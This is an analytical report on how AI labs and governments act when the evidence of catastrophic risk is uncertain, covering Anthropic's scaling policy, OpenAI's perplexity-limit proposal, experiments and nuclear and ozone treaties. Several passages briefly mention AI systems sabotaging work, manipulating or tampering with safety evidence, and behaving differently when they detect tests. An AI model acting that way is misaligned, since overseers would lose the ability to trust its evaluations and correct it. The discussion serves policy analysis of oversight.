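1. Whether the finding is real. Somebody may have put the sample in a dirty bottle.
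2. What it means. The arsenic may come from the rock, in which case it will stay, or from an old pump that they could replace.
3. Whether it meets the threshold. The World Health Organization's guideline is 10 micrograms, Bangladesh allows 50, and the households never wrote down a number.
4. Who must prove what. Either they keep drinking until somebody shows that the water is harmful, or they stop until somebody shows that it is safe.

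A household that wants to keep using the well needs to win only one of these arguments. If the four arguments are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being settled in favour of stopping, the chance that all of them are is 41 percent. If the last question gets the more permissive answer, the household doesn't need to win any of them, because everyone keeps drinking from the well while the argument lasts.

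### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic has faced all four arguments over whether its models could help a novice make a biological weapon. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Separate AI systems monitored conversations as they happened and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a preliminary limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, such a limit would slow down a thief trying to copy them.

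Anthropic's commitment to a stricter standard took effect for Opus 4 even though the company had not found that the model was dangerous. Its policy applied the standard to any model that reached a capability threshold, and also to any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, and that it might remove them if the model turned out not to have passed the threshold.

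A rule like this avoids most of the arguments, because nobody has to show that the danger exists. It probably helped that the blocking systems added only moderate computing costs and that Anthropic could keep selling the model.

Anthropic then tried to find out whether the danger was real. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, after efforts that included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and could not make a good case that it was low.

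### What a trial can and cannot settle

Karnofsky doesn't name the trial and describes its results as forthcoming. A large trial on the same question came out that month and may be the one he meant. By early 2025, as METR (2026) recounts, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work, which the trial was meant to test.

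Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble making a virus from scratch. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, or about four people compared with five.

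The trial found no clear difference with AI, but so few people finished that the true effect could be almost anywhere from nine percentage points worse to seven points better. A seven-point gain would double a novice's chances. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, but describes this only as a positive trend. This is weaker evidence than 16 heads in 17 coin tosses, because the same people attempted all the steps and a few talented participants could have swayed the results on most of them. A worried reader can conclude that the effect exists and the trial was too small to catch it, while an unworried reader can conclude that researchers looked hard and found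 nothing.

Even if both accepted that mid-2025 models gave beginners little help, they could still disagree about what follows from that. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared six months later, developers had released better models. The trial also measured how much AI helps beginners, who may gain less from it than a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise.

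The trial did narrow one disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold boost from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. So even a dramatic result might not persuade people who require evidence of a large increase in danger.

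### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the gap that Anthropic found itself in, which he thinks could be vast. A company enters it when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and leaves it when somebody can make a broadly compelling case that the risk is high.

More research may not settle a dispute over evidence, because experiments can reduce uncertainty about a risk but can't change the standards people apply to it. Suppose a company will call a risk low only if the evidence puts it below 1 percent, while rivals and governments will act only if the evidence puts it above 20 percent. The best tests available put the risk somewhere between 0.5 and 30 percent, so nobody can make either case. Better tests then narrow the range to between 4 and 8 percent. Everyone now has a good idea of the risk, but still nobody can make either case, because the whole range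 lies between the two thresholds.

Karnofsky now thinks the first plans for conditional commitments were wrong to assume a single "risk line" that a company would reach early enough to avoid endangering people, but late enough for its warnings to have a realistic chance of moving governments. A company that must prove its models safe will stop near the start of the grey zone, when it has nothing alarming to show anyone. If it keeps going until it has evidence that would convince the world, it may already be taking a large risk.

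### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. When the evidence was unclear, this old rule required whoever wanted to continue to show that the measures were good enough.

Since Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists both for each capability threshold. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It has made some further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

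Promises to publish have largely replaced the old promise to stop. Anthropic now issues a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress on them. It also issues Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risk. It aims to have outsiders review these reports.

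Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen. Besides his doubts about pausing alone, Karnofsky adds a reason concerning the company's own staff. When ASL-3 was the next target, people knew what they had to build and worked on it urgently. The level after that seemed out of reach. They could try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

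He adds that the old policy put "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. Any conditional pause has this serious defect. If finding that a model meets the condition for a pause means the company must stop, possibly for years, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to find that it doesn't. The temptation to read the evidence leniently grows with the strictness of the promised response.

Critics answer that such temptations are why companies should bind themselves tightly in advance, since a vaguer policy leaves even more room for wishful thinking. Karnofsky partly agrees but replies that AI changes quickly, and a rigid promise may commit a company to something that does little for safety. Staff may then follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose, and the rule may provoke a backlash against all safety work.

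Some critics went further and took the rewrite as a sign that the whole conditional approach had failed. They argued that years of work had gone into testing whether the conditions for action had been met, but almost no company or government had made a binding commitment to act if they were. They would rather have spent that effort persuading governments to slow AI directly. Defenders of the rewrite answered that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown.

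The critics are right that rivals cannot work out from the new policy, version 3.4, what Anthropic will do if it can show neither safety nor danger. But the old policy's definite answer was worth less than it appeared if Anthropic was always likely to rewrite it as the next threshold came near.

Events in November 2026 showed that the new policy still allows Anthropic to hold back. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address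 security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic therefore decides for itself whether its progress is sufficient. Outsiders also couldn't be sure whether it had paused release or training, since ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. The difference would matter a great deal to a rival deciding whether to respond.

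### Deciding whether a model is over the line

People can also agree on what a model does but disagree about whether that meets the condition. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it determined that the model had not crossed one of its capability thresholds. In the same announcement, it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.

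More precise wording helps less than one might expect. Version 3.4 contains a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

In the policy's worked example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 81 times. Nobody can simply measure whether the pace has doubled, because the baseline is the progress Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and a year without that help can't be observed. If the company also hired hundreds of people and bought more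 chips that year, a sceptic can attribute the speedup to those changes instead.

Anthropic anticipates this by asking only that automation be a "plausible" explanation for much of the doubling. That puts the burden of proof on whoever argues against caution. The assessors would still have to agree that progress had doubled, which requires a way to measure it.

### One number for every lab

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI adopted the same measure in its call for limits on AI capabilities, calling it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports.

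A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the next four tokens in a text are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, which is a kind of average probability, and perplexity is that number turned upside down, or 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would score 1. For N tokens:

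perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or loss. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example have losses of 1.39 and 0.69. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2 or lower.

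Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to pass a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

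Before labs could tie a commitment to a number, they would have to agree on how to calculate it. Such a trigger would still appeal to labs that disagree about alignment, because they would not have to settle what a model's bad behaviour means or wait for a dangerous skill to appear in a test.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one divides it into four tokens and the other into eight, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2. They predict the sentence equally well, but a limit that stops training when perplexity falls below 5 would stop only the second. Unless the limit corrected for this difference, Anthropic would look closer to it than OpenAI, so it would have a commercial reason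 to object even if it fully shared OpenAI's fears.

A simple solution to this problem is to test every model on the same text and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a reasonable third party could assemble a shared set of texts without much difficulty.

### Kaplan's reply

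Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The main one is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It therefore doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code.

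Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would push labs to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which creates alignment problems of its own. Labs could also develop better training methods while they waited.

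In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those built on base models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since a cap would give companies a strong reason to look for gains elsewhere.

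Labs could also game the measure, because a limit on low perplexity scores would reward making a model look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to the first word with a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would catch such a crude trick, but they might struggle to judge a lab that changed its training objective and claimed, perhaps truthfully, to have a good technical reason.

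Larsen and colleagues accept nearly all of these objections but still support the limit. They argue that it would slow development somewhat and that developers could amend it as they discovered its weaknesses. They worry more that unused improvements in algorithms would pile up, so that a company could catch up very quickly once it was free to use them, or another developer could steal them. They would therefore also restrict work on new pretraining algorithms. They note, too, that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a lab had kept to the limit.

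The two companies still agree on most of what a trigger needs. Both want measures that labs share, have published previously private figures, and connect the case for restraint to people's ability to oversee what AI systems do. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power.

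A dispute about which of these measures is best need not delay a commitment. Two labs could adopt several measures and agree to stop when any one of them passes its limit. That would make each measure harder to exploit, because a lab that moved its effort into reinforcement learning would show up in the figures for computing power. It would also cause more unnecessary stops. The labs would still have to choose the limits, on which there is less agreement. OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He may be too harsh, but a limit that can move and has no starting value doesn't yet commit anyone to stop.

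### Conditions that people later disown

Disputes about thresholds can also begin after a model has passed one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on an online forum for alignment researchers, asks readers to imagine the conditions for a pause that people would have written in 2020. It argues that models have already met those conditions and that developers should act as though they had signed such a commitment. On this view, people never quite break a conditional promise, because they decide each time that the latest achievement is not the one they were worried about.

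The natural reply is that the imagined conditions were badly chosen, because a capability that would have arrived whether or not the danger was real is no reason to pause. Fluent conversation may be one such capability, though in 2020 a machine that could pass for a human in conversation might have seemed a good place to stop. The biology trial gives this reply some support. A model that outscores 94 percent of virologists on questions about their own work would have worried almost anyone in 2020, yet beginners with models of that generation were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than beginners without them.

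People can say the test was flawed every time a model meets the condition for a commitment. One way to tell whether they have learned something or are evading the commitment is to ask whether anyone identified the flaw before the model met the condition. By this standard, it is fair to distrust high scores on written biology questions, because Karnofsky was already warning in 2024 that they couldn't show whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

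Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises the company for then treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision did come before Opus 4, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Version 3 also came before any model had crossed the thresholds that would have required a pause, but the company's leaders thought at the time that models might well cross them within two years. Version 3.4 is the ninth version of the policy in less than three years, and the fifth since February 2026. Even if each change was sensible, a rival could reasonably decide not to plan around the current text.

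Nobody actually wrote the 2020 conditions. People who reject them could earn trust by writing down now what would convince them, and why they won't be able to dismiss it in 2030.

### Who has to prove what

In the grey zone, where neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on the default. Governments face the same choice of default as companies, and two papers from 2025 approach it differently. In *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is valuable, but warn that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

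Casper and colleagues argue that developers control access to their models and have a large say in what anyone can study or publish. Harms that are easy to count also get more attention than diffuse or unprecedented ones. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to learn least about the risks that companies have the least interest in investigating. Casper and colleagues point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research for decades while the harm continued. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to uncover evidence.

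The two papers are close on that last point, since both recommend that governments make companies more open and support independent research. They differ mainly in emphasis and in how much a government may do in the meantime. The tobacco comparison is less decisive than it looks, because people remember the delay over cigarettes, which turned out to be deadly. They are less likely to remember products that caused alarm, turned out to be harmless and reached the public years late. Rules based on thin evidence may also target the wrong thing, as a limit on perplexity would if most of the danger came from reinforcement learning.

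How much proof to demand should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example with labs A and B, the labs lose far less from an unnecessary joint pause than from a catastrophe, so both do better by pausing together once the risk of catastrophe passes 20 percent. If each lab also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, because of the people it would harm, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Letting labs race until someone shows that catastrophe is more likely than not would therefore be far too permissive, even if labs considered only their own losses. The example also doesn't support making labs rule out all risk, because below these thresholds they would lose more from a pause than they would gain.

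Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry, once they reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research, make a strong argument that their models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It adds that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind such arguments and may be good at deceiving people, so analysts should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Developers would then also have to show that their models had not tampered with the evidence.

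## What do experiments and earlier treaties show about acting on uncertain evidence?

No group of AI developers has carried out a joint pause, so nobody knows how much they could disagree about the evidence and still maintain one. Researchers have studied a small version of the problem in experiments where groups of people pay to avoid a shared loss. Governments have faced larger versions when limiting nuclear tests and the chemicals that destroy ozone.

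### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave them €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group.

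If each player pays an equal share of the €120 target, €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each can expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Sharing the cost of the target therefore leaves players better off only at 90 percent. Even then, only about half of the groups reached the target, and the rest narrowly missed it. At the lower risks, groups generally failed.

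The groups that failed at 90 percent did not dispute the evidence, since the experimenters had told everyone the risk. But the players could only see each other's payments, not discuss them. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran almost the same game in Australia, with dollars instead of euros, and let players propose a group target and pledge an amount. The pledges were not binding, yet nine groups in ten reached the target. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which adding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success.

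In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players helped cooperative players keep paying when their group had fallen behind, but made no difference to determined free riders. The study suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to pay, but AI developers don't know which model would be the first they could not control. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters compared with not knowing how bad the damage would be.

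In the experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

With those rules, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In a second version, a spinning wheel decided the size of the loss afterwards, anywhere from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided it. In a third version, the loss was €15 again, but the wheel decided how many chips the group should have bought, anywhere from 100 to 200. No group avoided the loss. Nine bought too few chips to have any chance, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. When both the loss and the required number of chips were uncertain, every group failed again.

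The reason is that the last chip needed prevents the whole loss. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else has bought 15. A student who also buys 15 spends €6 and saves €15. No student gains by buying fewer if the others each buy 15, so this is a coordination game. Not knowing whether the loss would be €10 or €20 makes little difference, since either is more than €6.

Now suppose the number required could be anything from 100 to 200. Each chip past the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. Every chip also pays each student 5 cents, so a chip past the hundredth costs €1 and returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Each student would end up €14 better off if everyone bought all 20 chips than if nobody bought any. But each does better still by leaving the others to buy them, which makes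 the game a prisoner's dilemma.

The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can stand. If the required number lies somewhere in a range of R chips, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if R is at most 15/0.95, or 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each:

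| Chips required | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping, while no group escaped in the 140-to-160 version. Halving the uncertainty from 20 chips to 10 therefore made a great difference, but halving it from 100 to 50 would probably have achieved nothing.

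Pledges also became less informative as the range widened. In the 2012 experiment, students facing the 100-to-200 range pledged slightly more chips than those who knew the number (an average of 15.8 against 14.7), but then bought about half as many. Students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. A rival should therefore expect less from a developer's promise of restraint when nobody knows where the danger begins.

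The two-lab example shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose both labs accept that one of the next ten models will cause a catastrophe, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The first model carries a 10 percent risk, and at that level racing is each lab's best choice whatever the other does. If they survive it, the risk rises to one in nine for the second model, one in eight for the third, and so on up to one in two for the ninth. These risks are all below 60 percent, the level at which a lab would rather pause if its rival did. Without penalties, and treating each model as a separate round of the game, the labs would stop only before the tenth model, and they would have a 10 percent chance of getting that far.

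Some results are more encouraging. Hurlstone and colleagues also ran versions of their game in which the target could be anything from $0 to $240. Self-interested players would be expected to pay in about $11 per group, but the groups paid in $101 on average, and three in ten reached $120, the middle of the range. One likely reason is that players could see after each of ten rounds who was keeping their word, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students decided only once. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain danger point than with none.

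They were mainly interested in warnings that arrive late. Halfway through the game, they told some groups that the target had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Four of the ten groups given the wider range reached $120, hardly better than with no warning. Seven of the ten given the narrower range did, though with so few groups this difference could be due to chance. The narrower range did clearly raise payments, but only two of those ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

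Evidence about where control of AI would fail may therefore be more useful than further evidence of how bad the failure would be, but it would have to be precise. Real developers know less than the students, who knew the range and the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments had left out the case in which nobody knows the probabilities.

Developers could agree on a threshold of their own, as OpenAI proposes to do with perplexity. But crossing this shared threshold would not itself cause a disaster, so fear of disaster would not deter anyone from crossing it, and the parties would need to add a penalty. Two sets of treaty negotiations show how governments have dealt with this problem and what happened when the evidence changed.

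### New data and the test-ban talks

By 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and that July scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect violations. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives a detailed history of the talks. The scientists easily agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder because they resemble earthquakes on a seismometer, and there had been only one fully contained underground test, an American one called Rainier. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy released by 1,700 tons of TNT.

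The scientists had one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be upwards, while an earthquake makes the ground drop first at some stations. Two American physicists calculated that a network would need 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. After seven weeks, the conference recommended a system based on his plan.

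The experts had agreed on what would count as evidence but not on who would judge it, which are two of the four parts of a conditional commitment. The Western scientists wanted every suspicious event to lead to an on-site inspection, while the Soviet scientists wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. Their governments also disagreed about the purpose of the conference. The Soviet government thought it was a formality before a treaty, while the US government thought it would establish whether a treaty was feasible.

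Formal negotiations opened on October 31, 1958. That same month the United States carried out another series of underground tests, Hardtack II, and seismic data from two of the explosions showed that the first movements were weaker than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reach its 90 percent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then testified that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that a country could muffle a test by a factor of as much as 300 if it set off the explosion in a large enough cavity.

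American officials appear to have believed the new data. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records one of the experts from Geneva explaining that the data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. But they came from one side and helped the Americans who opposed a ban. The Soviet negotiators refused to study them for most of 1959, saying that the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified. The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported that the Soviets called the data an attempt to sabotage the talks, and commented that the way the White House had released the data did look deliberately misleading.

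When a joint working group examined the data late that year, some of the Soviet criticism proved substantial. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure their size. The two sides also disagreed about whether to count readings from distances at which the Earth's structure weakens the seismic waves. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached separate Soviet, British and American views to its report.

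The negotiators then disagreed over the number of inspections. By early 1963 the United States would accept eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. That summer they gave up on a complete ban and outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they already trusted their own instruments to detect violations. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

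Richards and Zavales show that the alarming estimates were badly wrong, and that the true number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that seismologists could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion was about zero. The first-movement method had proved unreliable, but in the 1960s seismologists found a much better one. It compares the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior, because the surface waves are relatively much stronger in earthquakes than in explosions. By the end of the decade, scientists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

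Better seismology alone might not have produced a complete ban. Many senators opposed one, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy, and both militaries wanted to keep testing. But the episode shows that an agreement is fragile when it rests on evidence from a single explosion and has no procedure for taking in later data. An AI commitment based on one incident or one evaluation would have the same weakness. Its parties could reduce that weakness by deciding beforehand who will collect further evidence, with what instruments, and how the terms will change in response.

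### One explosion at each other's test site

For a time in 1960, both sides had accepted the idea of banning only underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. American experts thought this meant about 19 kilotons. Later research found that the relation depends on the rock. For a yield of Y kilotons, Richards and Zavales give these formulas for the main test sites:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

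Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A seismic magnitude limit of 4.75 would therefore have allowed the United States tests of about 10 kilotons and the Soviet Union tests of about 2.5 kilotons. A limit on perplexity would have a similar flaw if it ignored differences in how models split text into tokens.

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the two governments agreed on a limit in kilotons, which they reached by bargaining. According to a recollection in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Henry Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and President Nixon then proposed 150 in Moscow. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* notes that the two sides also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because nobody could predict a test's yield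 exactly.

The United States and the Soviet Union still had to measure each other's tests from thousands of kilometres away. By the formulas above, a lawful 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to it would estimate its yield at roughly 470 kilotons. American specialists knew some correction was necessary but disagreed about its size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit, and the treaty remained unratified.

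In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to test the methods for measuring explosive yield by exploding one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides taking measurements at each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the yields would be between 100 and 150 kilotons and that the two sides would share the data from two methods. One method used distant seismometers. The other, CORRTEX, which the Americans preferred, calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb.

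The explosions took place in August and September 1988. After the second, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and unobtrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The American government was still arguing for its own method, but it could now cite results that Soviet scientists had helped to collect. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the experiment led to an agreed verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

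The experiment succeeded, but it only had to settle a dispute about instruments. The two governments had accepted the 150-kiloton limit fourteen years earlier, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. A joint measurement could settle the dispute because each bomb had one true yield that neither side could change afterwards. Rival AI developers could copy the method by each running their own tests on the other's model and comparing the results. That should work for skills such as hacking, but less well for alignment, because if the model detected the tests, even careful teams could both measure the same misleading behaviour.

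### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of governments acting on incomplete evidence. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

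DuPont, the largest producer, responded with something very like an if-then commitment, promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes what followed. DuPont helped pay for research and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. When the United States banned most CFC spray cans anyway, European governments did not follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. A 1987 White House document, now at the Reagan Library (2024), concluded that acting alone had not reduced emissions and would not do so next time.

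In the early 1980s, new reports from the US National Academy of Sciences put the likely loss of ozone at 2 to 4 percent instead of 10 to 15 percent, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural air movements had caused it.

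The evidence was still disputed when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, recalls that the case for acting was thin. He says that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and the available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed it falling.

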